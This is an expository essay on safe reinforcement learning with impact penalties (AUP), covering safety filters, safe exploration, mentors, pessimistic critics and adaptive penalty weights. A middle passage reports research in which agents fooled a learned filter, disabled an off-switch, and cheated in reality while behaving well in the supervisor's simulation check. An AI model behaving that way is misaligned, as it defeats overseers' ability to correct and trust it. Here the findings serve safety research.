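An AUP agent can train behind a safety filter without changing its learning rule. It proposes the action with the highest Q_AUP, or a random one while exploring. The filter allows the action or replaces it with another, the robot carries out the resulting action, and the agent updates its tables.

The penalty affects only what the agent proposes, and the filter keeps the robot in the certified set whatever the proposal. The robot therefore stays safe even if the penalty is zero, has the wrong sign or changes at random. If the certificate's assumptions hold with probability 1 − δ, the robot stays in the set throughout training with at least that probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for finite environments, covering the whole learning phase. Its filter uses only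 the part of the dynamics that matters for safety, but the engineers must know that part in advance.

The argument holds only if the filter checks every action the robot carries out, including random moves and no-ops, and ignores the penalty. A filter that relaxed whenever the penalty was low could allow unsafe actions when the penalty was wrong. The filter also has to judge every proposed action correctly, however strange. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

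Turner and colleagues expected AUP to work with safe training, but they didn't test the two together in 2019 or in their SafeLife paper, and a published test is hard to find. They did explain that safe training alone is not enough, because an agent that trains safely on a wrong objective can still end up with a thoroughly undesirable policy.

So the robot can be safe while it learns, but it is much less clear whether it can learn the right penalty. The convergence theorem for AUP requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the filter prevents this.

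### A corridor with a locked door

Suppose, for example, that an agent in a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4, can move left, move right or do nothing. The engineers have certified only states 0, 1 and 2, so the filter substitutes a no-op whenever the agent tries to move right from state 2. State 2 has a lever that permanently locks the door to state 4. The only side goal gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in state 4, and the discount is 0.9.

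In the full corridor, the values for this side goal are easy to work out:

- Staying in state 4 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- State 3 is one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and state 2 is worth 8.1.
- A no-op in state 2 wastes a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.
- Pulling the lever in state 2 is worth 0, because the agent can never reach state 4 again.

The true penalty for pulling the lever is therefore 7.29. SCALE is also 7.29, so with λ = 0.67, pulling the lever reduces the agent's reward by 0.67.

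An agent that stays in states 0 to 2 never receives the side goal's reward. If its table starts at zero, every entry remains zero, and the penalty for pulling the lever is 0 − 0 = 0. If pulling the lever brings a task reward of 0.01, the agent will pull it. More training won't help, because the estimates have already converged.

Starting the table at 10 doesn't help either. The robot never moves right from state 2, so that entry stays at 10 whether or not the door is locked. The no-op and the lever both end up at 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the penalty is again zero.

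The penalty can still be exact for side goals inside the set. If the side goal were in state 0 and the lever locked the way there, the agent would learn the full 7.29, because the best route from state 2 to state 0 never leaves the set.

Other side goals could also produce a penalty for the lever. If a side goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the door is unlocked, the no-op has a value of 10 and the lever has a value of 1, so the penalty is 9. Some of the random side goals in the AUP grid worlds would reward an unlocked door in this way. But the penalty would be 9 whether the door led to a workshop or an empty cupboard.

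The corridor is most worrying when the certified set is supposed to grow. If the engineers certify states 3 and 4 next month, an agent that has left the lever alone could then visit state 4 and learn the correct penalty. An agent that pulled the lever in the first week couldn't, because the door would be locked.

A filter can cause a simpler problem by blocking the no-op itself, for example when coasting would take the robot into the press. The robot then never carries out a no-op in that state, so the penalty compares every other action there with an initial guess of the no-op's value. The engineers could instead use the filter's substitute action, such as full braking, as the baseline, since the robot carries it out and the agent can learn its value.

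### How overridden actions bias the estimates

When the filter turns a move to the right into a no-op, the program has to decide which entry in the table to update. Langlois and Everitt study algorithms that update the entry for the action the robot actually carried out. They compare Q-learning with *Sarsa*, which replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of one particular next action a′:

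Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Overrides create two candidates for a′. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and *empirical Sarsa* uses the action the robot carries out after any override.

The corridor shows how much this matters. Let an agent pursue the side goal in state 4 while a supervisor blocks some of its attempts to move from state 2 to state 3, at random. Once learning has settled, the algorithms give state 2 these values:

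| Attempts allowed | Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Half | 8.1 | 7.36 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.74 |
| None | The initial guess for moving right | 0 |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the world without overrides, as long as the robot keeps carrying out every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account, and it converges under the same condition if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none. A filter that always blocks an action violates the condition that all three algorithms share. Adding random moves doesn't fix this, because the filter blocks those as well.

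Q-learning's estimates don't account for the filter's occasional overrides. This is useful for the side-goal tables, because the penalty should measure the agent's effect on the world, not the filter's behavior. It is a nuisance for Q_AUP, because the agent keeps planning routes that the filter blocks.

An agent that does learn about overrides may learn to prevent them. Langlois and Everitt trained agents in a grid world where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off-switch. The agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and those trained with empirical Sarsa disabled it. In another grid world, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The empirical Sarsa agents avoided the bottle, but the other two kinds drank it because their algorithms ignore overrides, including harmful ones.

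The most troubling result came from an *evolution strategy*, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward. The agent could cheat by exploiting a flaw in its task, either in a simulation or in reality, where the rewards were higher. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy cheated there. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found a policy that cheated in reality but not in the simulation.

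This trick would not work against a filter that checks each action just before the robot carries it out, because such a filter doesn't evaluate the policy. The agent might still gain by switching the filter off, so the engineers have to count every state with a disabled filter as unsafe for the certificate to cover the filter too.

### Optimal learning under a filter

The program can instead update the entry for the action the agent proposed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the filter as part of the environment. Moving right from state 2 is then an action that leaves the robot where it is, and the agent can try it any number of times. The usual convergence theorems apply again in this *filtered* environment. But the filter must stay the same, so the agent faces a new learning problem each time the engineers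 enlarge the certified set.

Oh and colleagues assume a *perfect* filter. Such a filter works with the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever, and it intervenes only when an action could take the system out of that set. They also assume that the dynamics don't change, that rewards are bounded and that every episode starts inside the set. They then prove three things:

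- The system stays in the set throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the real one.

So a good enough filter doesn't stop an agent from earning as much in the long run as the best safe agent could. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the best policy under a safety constraint may still earn less than an unconstrained one. For example, if state 3 is a pit, no safe agent can collect the reward in state 4, with or without the filter.

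The assumption of a perfect filter may not hold for an agent that doesn't know its dynamics. If state 3 is harmless but nobody has proved it, the filter is stricter than it needs to be and the third result fails. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an action may look risky only because the agent knows little about it, and how the agent may have to take that action to learn that it is safe. More safety during training can therefore lead to a worse final policy.

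Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car never hit anything in five training runs on each task. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some collisions, though fewer than either unfiltered method, one of which was CPO. With both filters, the final policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The first filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because the car wasted less time on crashes.

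These are good results for the task reward, but they don't carry over to AUP as one might hope, because the theorem takes the reward as given, whereas AUP calculates part of its reward from the side-goal values. In the filtered corridor, those values leave out states 3 and 4, so an AUP agent that learned perfectly there would maximise a penalised reward in which pulling the lever carries no penalty. If pulling it earned any reward, the theorem would practically guarantee that the agent learned to pull it.

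### Why the agent can't just try everything

One could let the agent leave the set occasionally to complete its tables. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what this policy leads to if an agent insists on learning everything. They consider agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a modest standard, since an agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as is possible from there.

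Suppose the agent has tried moving right from state 2 a hundred times, always with poor results, and decides never to do it again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt leads to maximal reward forever. The agent would fail in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. They conclude that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs.

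Suppose that one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. For ε = 1%, it is below 1% after 500 attempts. So with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", which is Cohen and colleagues' term for no longer being able to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one might stop exploring.

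The theorem doesn't rule out safe learning, because its premise doesn't hold for an agent with a certificate. The engineers' assumptions about the dynamics exclude some environments in advance, and the agent gives up any claim to optimality in those. An agent with prior beliefs can do the same without the engineers. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can take a certain reward of ½ or test an action that might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Testing the action is worthwhile at the very start. But if a test at step 100 fails, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and it is right to stop testing. It may miss the higher reward, just as the agent in the corridor may never see state 4.

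### Sets defined by the ability to return

An agent can have a high impact without leaving the safe set. In the corridor, state 2 is inside the certified set whether or not the door is locked. Similarly, a certificate about the press doesn't protect the vases, and a backup controller that returns the robot to its charging point doesn't repair broken vases.

Another approach is to define safety as the ability to undo what one has done. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy *δ-safe* if the agent could be recalled at a random time T and still get home with probability at least δ:

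E[ P(the agent gets home from S_T) ] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the agent's state at the moment of recall, and the average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

They apply this test to policies instead of individual states for two reasons. First, the safety of a path can depend on how often the agent uses it. If each trip carries a 1% risk of a rockfall that traps the agent, an agent that makes ten trips has about a 90% chance of avoiding one, but an agent that goes back and forth forever will certainly be trapped. Second, the agent needs to know more than that some way home exists. If one of two passages leads home and the other is a trap, an agent that can't tell them apart has only an even chance of getting home.

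Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but not back up them. Its score was the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy:

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
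|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement did worst because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution helped a rover explore, but raising the requirement from 70% to 98% reduced exploration.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the return requirement with a safe set that grows. The agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. It starts from states known to be safe and models a safety score with a Gaussian process. It enters a new state only if it is confident that the state is safe and has routes there and back through states it also believes to be safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has found every state it can safely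 reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

On a smaller patch of Mars, this agent explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. Without the return requirement it quickly got stuck, and without the safety requirement it drove over the edge of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed multiplier instead of the theoretical one, so their theorem doesn't fully cover this experiment.

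Even this thorough explorer would not solve the corridor if state 3 were a real hazard, because it would never get to state 4.

The ability to return does help in another way, by limiting the true penalty. If the agent could reverse the lever in a single step, pulling it would delay the trip to state 4 by one step more than a no-op does. Its value would be 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56, and its true penalty would be only 0.73. The agent's own estimate would still be zero, since it has never been to state 4, but the error would be a tenth of what it was with the permanent lever. Turner and colleagues' bound for states that can reach each other within k steps covers every side goal with rewards between 0 and 1, including goals in places the agent has never visited. A filter that blocks any lever the agent can't reverse therefore limits the real impact, even if the engineers don't know what is behind the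 door.

For this to work, returning has to mean restoring the whole state, including the door and vases, whereas the Mars rovers only had to bring themselves back. Turner and colleagues point out that preserving the way back to the initial state is often impossible because so many changes are irreversible. A robot that turns steel into widgets can't turn them back, so its engineers would have to decide which changes count. They would then be making some of the lists that impact penalties were meant to avoid.

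### Asking a mentor for help

A person who has been to state 4 could tell the agent to leave the lever alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that pure trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, and that agents in high-stakes settings should have a supervisor to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without other information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

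Their agent has a *mentor*, who shows on request what they would do in the current state. The method assumes *local generalization*, meaning that if the mentor's action in one state is safe, it is nearly as safe in a similar state. At each step, the agent works out what action an ordinary learning algorithm would take. If the mentor has chosen that action in a state within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

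Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, the agent's total risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The number of questions the agent asks grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), more slowly than T, so the agent gradually learns to act without help. They then show that an algorithm with such a guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even with no initial knowledge of the environment and no resets.

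Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent that runs for a million steps asks its mentor roughly 32,000 questions if the dimension n is 1 and 530,000 if it is 10. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's behavior, so an agent with a careless mentor can be nearly as careless. Unlike this method, a certificate guarantees safety outright, but it needs prior knowledge of the dynamics.

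Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking. They prefer demonstrations to a veto in complex environments, because a mentor may avoid a dangerous course of action out of habit without being able to recognise the danger.

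Demonstrations could also supply missing values in an AUP agent's tables, since Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by someone else. Suppose a human operator who knows how to pass state 3 safely drives the robot through the corridor while the agent updates its side-goal table with α = 1, starting from zero. On the first drive, the operator waits in state 4 for 44 steps, which raises the value of staying there to 9.90. The move from state 3 to state 4 gets a value of 8.91 on the second drive, and the move from state 2 to state 3 gets 8.02 on the third. The next time the robot takes the no-op in state 2, the value of that action rises to 7.22. The penalty for pulling the lever is then 7.22 instead of zero, within 1% of the true value, and the agent has never left the certified set on its own. The operator has to make these drives before the agent has a reason to pull the lever.

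## Making an unfinished penalty err towards caution

When nobody can demonstrate the missing values, the agent can still assume the worst about them. An ordinary AUP agent starts training as if its actions had no impact, because equal starting values give every action a penalty of zero.

### The largest penalty the data allow

Suppose the agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on each side-goal value instead of a single estimate. If Q_i(s, a) lies between L_a and U_a, and Q_i(s, no-op) lies between L_0 and U_0, it follows from the definition of the penalty that goal i can contribute at most

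max( U_a − L_0, U_0 − L_a )

For example, if the action's value is between 3 and 5 and the no-op's is between 4 and 6, the difference could be as large as 6 − 3 = 3. The midpoints, 4 and 5, would give a penalty of only 1. The agent's penalty is the sum of the largest differences over all its side goals. If the bounds are right, this total is never below the penalty that a fully trained agent would compute.

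AUP needs two changes. First, the agent needs a fixed scale, because SCALE also depends on the no-op's values and could be zero if their lower bounds are zero. Second, the agent has to subtract the penalty when it chooses an action. An ordinary AUP agent chooses from Q_AUP, whose entry for an action doesn't reflect any penalty until the agent has tried that action.

With no data, this agent would never move. In the AUP grid worlds, every value could be anything from 0 to 250, so every action except the no-op has a worst-case penalty of 250 per side goal. Standing still can't bring that penalty below 125, because an untried action could still be worth 0 or 250. The worst-case penalty would be 125 if the agent learned that the no-op was worth exactly 125, and larger for any other no-op value.

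The engineers have to break this deadlock with something they already know, such as a safe seed or a rough model with error bounds. In the corridor with the lever, it is enough for the agent to know the part it has certified. It has never moved right from state 2, so that move could be worth anything from 0 to 10. A no-op there delays the move by a step and is worth between 0 and 9. Nobody has pulled the lever, so pulling it could also be worth anything from 0 to 10, and its worst-case penalty is 10. The true penalty is 7.29, and the ordinary AUP agent estimated it at zero.

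Stepping left from state 2 is harmless, but the simple bound gives it a worst-case penalty of 9, almost as much as the lever. The agent can get a tighter bound by calculating both values together, because it knows that it can step left and come back. If state 2 is worth v, a no-op is worth 0.9v and a step to the left is worth 0.81v. They differ by 0.09v, which is at most 0.9. With a fixed scale of 10 and λ = 0.67, pulling the lever reduces the agent's score by 0.67 and stepping left reduces it by at most 0.06. The agent can move around with little penalty, and a task reward of 0.01 is no longer enough to make it pull the lever.

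A large enough task reward still would. The bound also can't correct a penalty that would be too small even with exact values, as with the off-switch.

In finite environments, the agent can compute valid bounds from its own data. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for episodes of fixed length that keeps a set of models consistent with the data so far. The best return possible under any of these models is an upper bound on the optimal value, and the current policy's worst return under any of them is a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold in every episode at once. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such bounds for safety-sensitive uses because they are available before training ends.

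Bounds that are valid may still be too wide to use. Always answering "between zero and the maximum" would be correct, so Dann and colleagues also limit how long the bounds can stay wide. To find a policy within ε of the best, their algorithm needs at most about

|S||A|H²/ε² + |S|²|A|H³/ε

episodes of H steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a world the size of AUP's off-switch world, with 19 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, getting within 1 of the best return could take about 14 million episodes. The AUP experiments used 6,000. The algorithm also seeks out actions that might turn out to be valuable, so it would need a safety filter while it collects its data.

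### Pessimistic safety critics

A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to end in failure. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained one to overestimate the danger. Their agent starts with no model of the world and no safe controller. The environment tells it only whether it has just failed. The method works like this:

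1. The critic learns from past experience as in Q-learning, with an extra term that raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the records. Actions the agent has little experience of therefore look more dangerous.
2. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.
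3. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.
4. Each policy update must keep the estimated failure rate within a limit χ and may change the policy only slightly.

The threshold in step 2 is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the limit on the failure rate and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, an action passes only if the critic estimates its risk at 0.02% or less. If more than 3% of episodes in the previous round failed, the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

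Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain that a critic that overestimated danger too much would reject every action and stop the agent altogether. Step 3 prevents this by making the agent act anyway. The agent will therefore sometimes act dangerously, and the researchers acknowledge that this breaks their guarantee early in training.

The method was tested on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and making a four-legged robot walk. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. But quite a few failures occurred even with χ set to zero. The failure rate usually took about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps, to fall to the chosen limit. Giving the agent 1,000 states labelled safe or unsafe in advance significantly reduced failures in the car task.

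Their main theorem bounds the probability of failure in an episode after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2d) · γE/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, d limits the change in the policy, and E is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With the experiments' settings, γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400E. The only bound on E known in advance is 2, so the theorem's bound on the failure probability could be as high as 2,800, though no probability exceeds 1. Cancelling that term would take an average overestimate of about 28, but the critic's estimates never exceed 1. So the evidence for this method is its measured failure rate, and the theorem adds very little at these settings.

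Critics that are not made deliberately pessimistic tend to underestimate cost, which is the dangerous direction. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. An agent that minimizes cost tends to pick an action whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so the agent expects a cost of 9 on average.

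Gao and colleagues correct for this by storing the unsafe states the agent has visited and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. This greatly reduced violations, but the agent has to visit some unsafe states before it can store any.

Independent random errors raise AUP's penalty on average. The formula takes the absolute difference between two values, so when each estimate has its own error, equal values look different and the difference counts as impact. Errors that both estimates share cancel out.

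Another way to add pessimism is to train several critics and use the most cautious estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and describes it as a heuristic. This method can't help when all the critics make the same mistake.

Prior experience seems to matter more. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent had to cross a map without entering a military zone or driving around a school during school hours. With a critic trained in advance, it committed almost no violations. With a critic that learned along the way, it still committed violations, though 87% and 83% fewer than the two other agents that reliably solved the task.

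### Pessimism with a safe policy to fall back on

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy that is known to be safe. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to the critic's worst-case estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the cautious policy's action instead. With a budget of 10 and 6 already spent, the agent may take an action with a worst-case future cost of 3, but not one with a worst-case future cost of 5.

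The agent learns in a simulation based on its own model. Whenever the cautious policy would take over, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover if it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain keeps the agent exploring.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so it doesn't stay stuck with the cautious policy. The proofs require a calibrated model and a cautious policy that is safe under all the dynamics the model initially allows.

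Finding the worst possible dynamics is intractable, so the method adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step. The multiple used in the proof can be very large: about 5,900 with γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, costs of at most 1 and error bounds of two standard deviations. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add almost 6 to the cost of every step, and the cautious policy would control the agent most of the time.

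The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, whose calibration nobody has proved. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, and on a pole-balancing task using only camera images. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy over five runs without exceeding the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work two problems that matter on a factory floor: guarantees about particular states instead of expected costs, and learning without resets.

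All these critics learn from a signal that marks failures or costs, so they cover only the harms somebody has listed, as a certificate does.

### Adjusting the weight after each harm

Overman and Bayati keep AUP's penalty and adjust its weight, λ, while the agent is running. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest

U(s, a) − λ_t · Δ(s, a)

where U is the action's usefulness for the task and Δ is AUP's penalty without the scale. The side-goal values in Δ can also be other scores, such as ratings from a language model. The agent then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

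λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful step raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One harmful step therefore balances nineteen harmless ones, so the weight has no net change when 5% of steps are harmful.

The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds of pedestrians. When the step size was too small, the robot didn't become cautious quickly enough and hit people.

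The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After t + 1 steps, the average loss is exactly α + (λ_{t+1} − λ_0)/(η(t + 1)). Let Λ be a weight so high that the agent always prefers the no-op, or whatever other baseline action the engineers have chosen. If the baseline is harmless, the weight falls whenever it is at Λ or above, so it can never exceed Λ + η. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + ( (Λ − λ_0)/η + 1 ) / (t + 1)

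This bound holds for any sequence of events, with no assumptions about probabilities, but it can take many steps to become useful. With Λ = 10, λ_0 = 0 and η = 0.1, the last term is 101/(t + 1). After 100 steps it is 1.01, so the bound is uninformative, because the loss never exceeds 1. The term takes 2,020 steps to fall to 0.05.

Overman and Bayati show that the outcome can be this bad. Suppose an agent can choose between the baseline action and a harmful one that is more useful by 10 and has a penalty of 1. It will choose the harmful action until the penalty weight reaches 10. If the weight rises by 0.095 per step, the agent takes 106 harmful steps in a row. A step size of 1 reduces this to 11, but makes the weight swing more widely afterwards.

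Starting at λ_0 = 10 leaves only 1/(t + 1), but the agent then takes only the baseline action at first. The weight falls by 0.005 per step, so an action whose benefit equals its penalty becomes attractive only after about 1,800 harmless steps. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) suggested that engineers do something similar by hand, lowering λ until the agent starts to behave effectively. Setting α to zero would go further and limit the agent's total lifetime loss to at most 101 in the first example, but the weight would never come down again.

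### When the weight has nothing to multiply

The proof requires every action except the baseline to have a positive penalty. If the side-goal values all start equal, every penalty is zero, and raising the weight doesn't change that. The agent would keep doing harm while the weight rose. After 1,000 harmful steps the weight would be 95, and the agent might freeze once the side-goal values began to differ. It would take 19,000 harmless steps to bring the weight back to zero.

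A weaker condition is enough for safety, namely that every *harmful* action has a penalty of at least κ. If no action is more useful than the baseline by more than B, and the errors in the side-goal scores add up to at most σ, then a weight of

B / (κ − 2σ)

rules out all harmful actions. With B = 1 and κ = 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough if the scores are exact. With σ = 0.2 it has to be 10, and with σ = 0.25 the formula gives no finite weight. The theorem also treats the scores as fixed. For an agent that is still learning them, the same argument works only if a single weight is high enough for every version of its tables.

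Another demanding assumption is that the baseline is harmless. If a robot coasts into the press when it does nothing, its no-op is harmful, and raising λ only makes it coast more often. Lekeufack and colleagues allow the cautious choice a few steps to take effect, since even a very careful robot can't stop at once, but they note that a safe choice may not exist. Using the safety filter's substitute action as the baseline helps too, because that action keeps the robot away from the press.

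Someone also has to notice the harm. If a broken vase goes unreported, the weight falls as though nothing had happened. Reports that arrive up to D steps late increase the bound by only D/(t + 1), but reports that are wrong by up to σ in the same direction every time can increase it by σ permanently.

### Tests in a grid world and in text games

Overman and Bayati compared their method with a fixed weight in a grid world where an agent crosses land inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent used exact side-goal values, so the experiment didn't test an unfinished penalty. Under the definitions used, both entering and staying in an occupied cell count as harm, so the baseline wasn't always harmless and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

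Over five runs of 1,000 steps, both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps. The adaptive agent earned slightly more reward, 70 against 62, and its rate of harm varied much less between runs. In separate 70-step runs, it harmed fewer animals than the fixed-weight agent in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since winter is the safer time to explore. But the adaptive agent did more harm over the two seasons combined, because the method controls how often harm occurs, not how much harm is done.

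They also tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each action was, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and only avoidable violations counted as losses. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps, starting from a weight of zero:

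| Target rate | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates were close to their targets after 100 steps, much sooner than in the worst case. One reason is that the weight peaked below 1 on average, so it didn't have far to climb. The agent with a 15% target earned as much as the unrestrained one in the first game and about a fifth less in the second. Sonnet both rated the actions and identified the violations, so any violations it failed to recognise are missing from the table.

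### A rate of harm and a certificate

A 5% target for the long-run rate of harm is very different from a certificate with a 5% chance of failure. Over the 80,000 random moves of AUP's grid-world training, an agent that met the target would still do harm about 4,000 times, whereas the certificate would give a 95% chance that none of the harms it covers happened. The weight rule also lowers λ after every harmless step, so it keeps weakening the penalty until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati accept that a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

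The weight rule does have the advantage of needing no model of the dynamics. It suits harms that are frequent, visible and minor enough to learn from, such as scuffs on the factory floor. It can also work alongside a safety filter. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the same kind of calibration with control barrier functions, although it again bounds the calibrated loss only on average. In a factory, the engineers could use the filter to block any action that might reach the press, and use observed harms to set the weight of the penalty on the remaining actions.

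## Where high-dimensional learned dynamics break the guarantees

The factory robot in the braking example has two state variables, its distance from the press and its speed. A quadrotor has twelve (three coordinates, three angles and a rate of change for each), and an agent that works from camera images may have thousands. Engineers can put a safety filter on any of these systems, but proving that the filter works gets harder with more variables, partly because the calculations grow too large and partly because the assumptions behind them become hard to believe.

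### Covering every state

Fisac and colleagues compute their safety function on a grid, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use one to check their Lyapunov condition. At 100 cells per variable, a grid over twelve variables has 10²⁴ cells. Checking them all at a billion cells a second would take about 30 million years.

Even a coarse grid with ten cells per variable has 10¹² cells in twelve dimensions, and coarsening the grid makes Berkenkamp and colleagues' test harder to pass. The test requires a margin proportional to the distance between a state and its nearest grid point, so cells ten times as wide need ten times the margin, and many states will then fail. The maximum distance also grows with the dimension, from 0.7 times the grid spacing in two dimensions to 1.7 times in twelve.

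Sum-of-squares programming doesn't need a grid, but its matrices grow rapidly with the number of variables. The solver writes a polynomial of degree 2d as zᵀQz, where z lists every monomial of degree at most d. For n variables, z has C(n + d, d) entries. If V has degree six and the dynamics are cubic, V′ has degree eight, so d = 4 and z has 15 entries for two variables, 1,820 for twelve and 316,251 for fifty. With fifty variables, Q has about 50 billion distinct entries and takes 400 gigabytes to store. In tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT took roughly nine times as long for every two variables added between four and eight, even on linear systems.

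A quadratic V takes far less computation, with only 91 entries for twelve variables, but it certifies very little of the true region in high dimensions. For two independent copies of x′ = −x + x³, the largest usable disc covers 79% of the true region, while for twelve copies the largest ball covers only 0.03%. Using sixth powers raises that to 20%, but the solver then needs the list of 1,820 entries.

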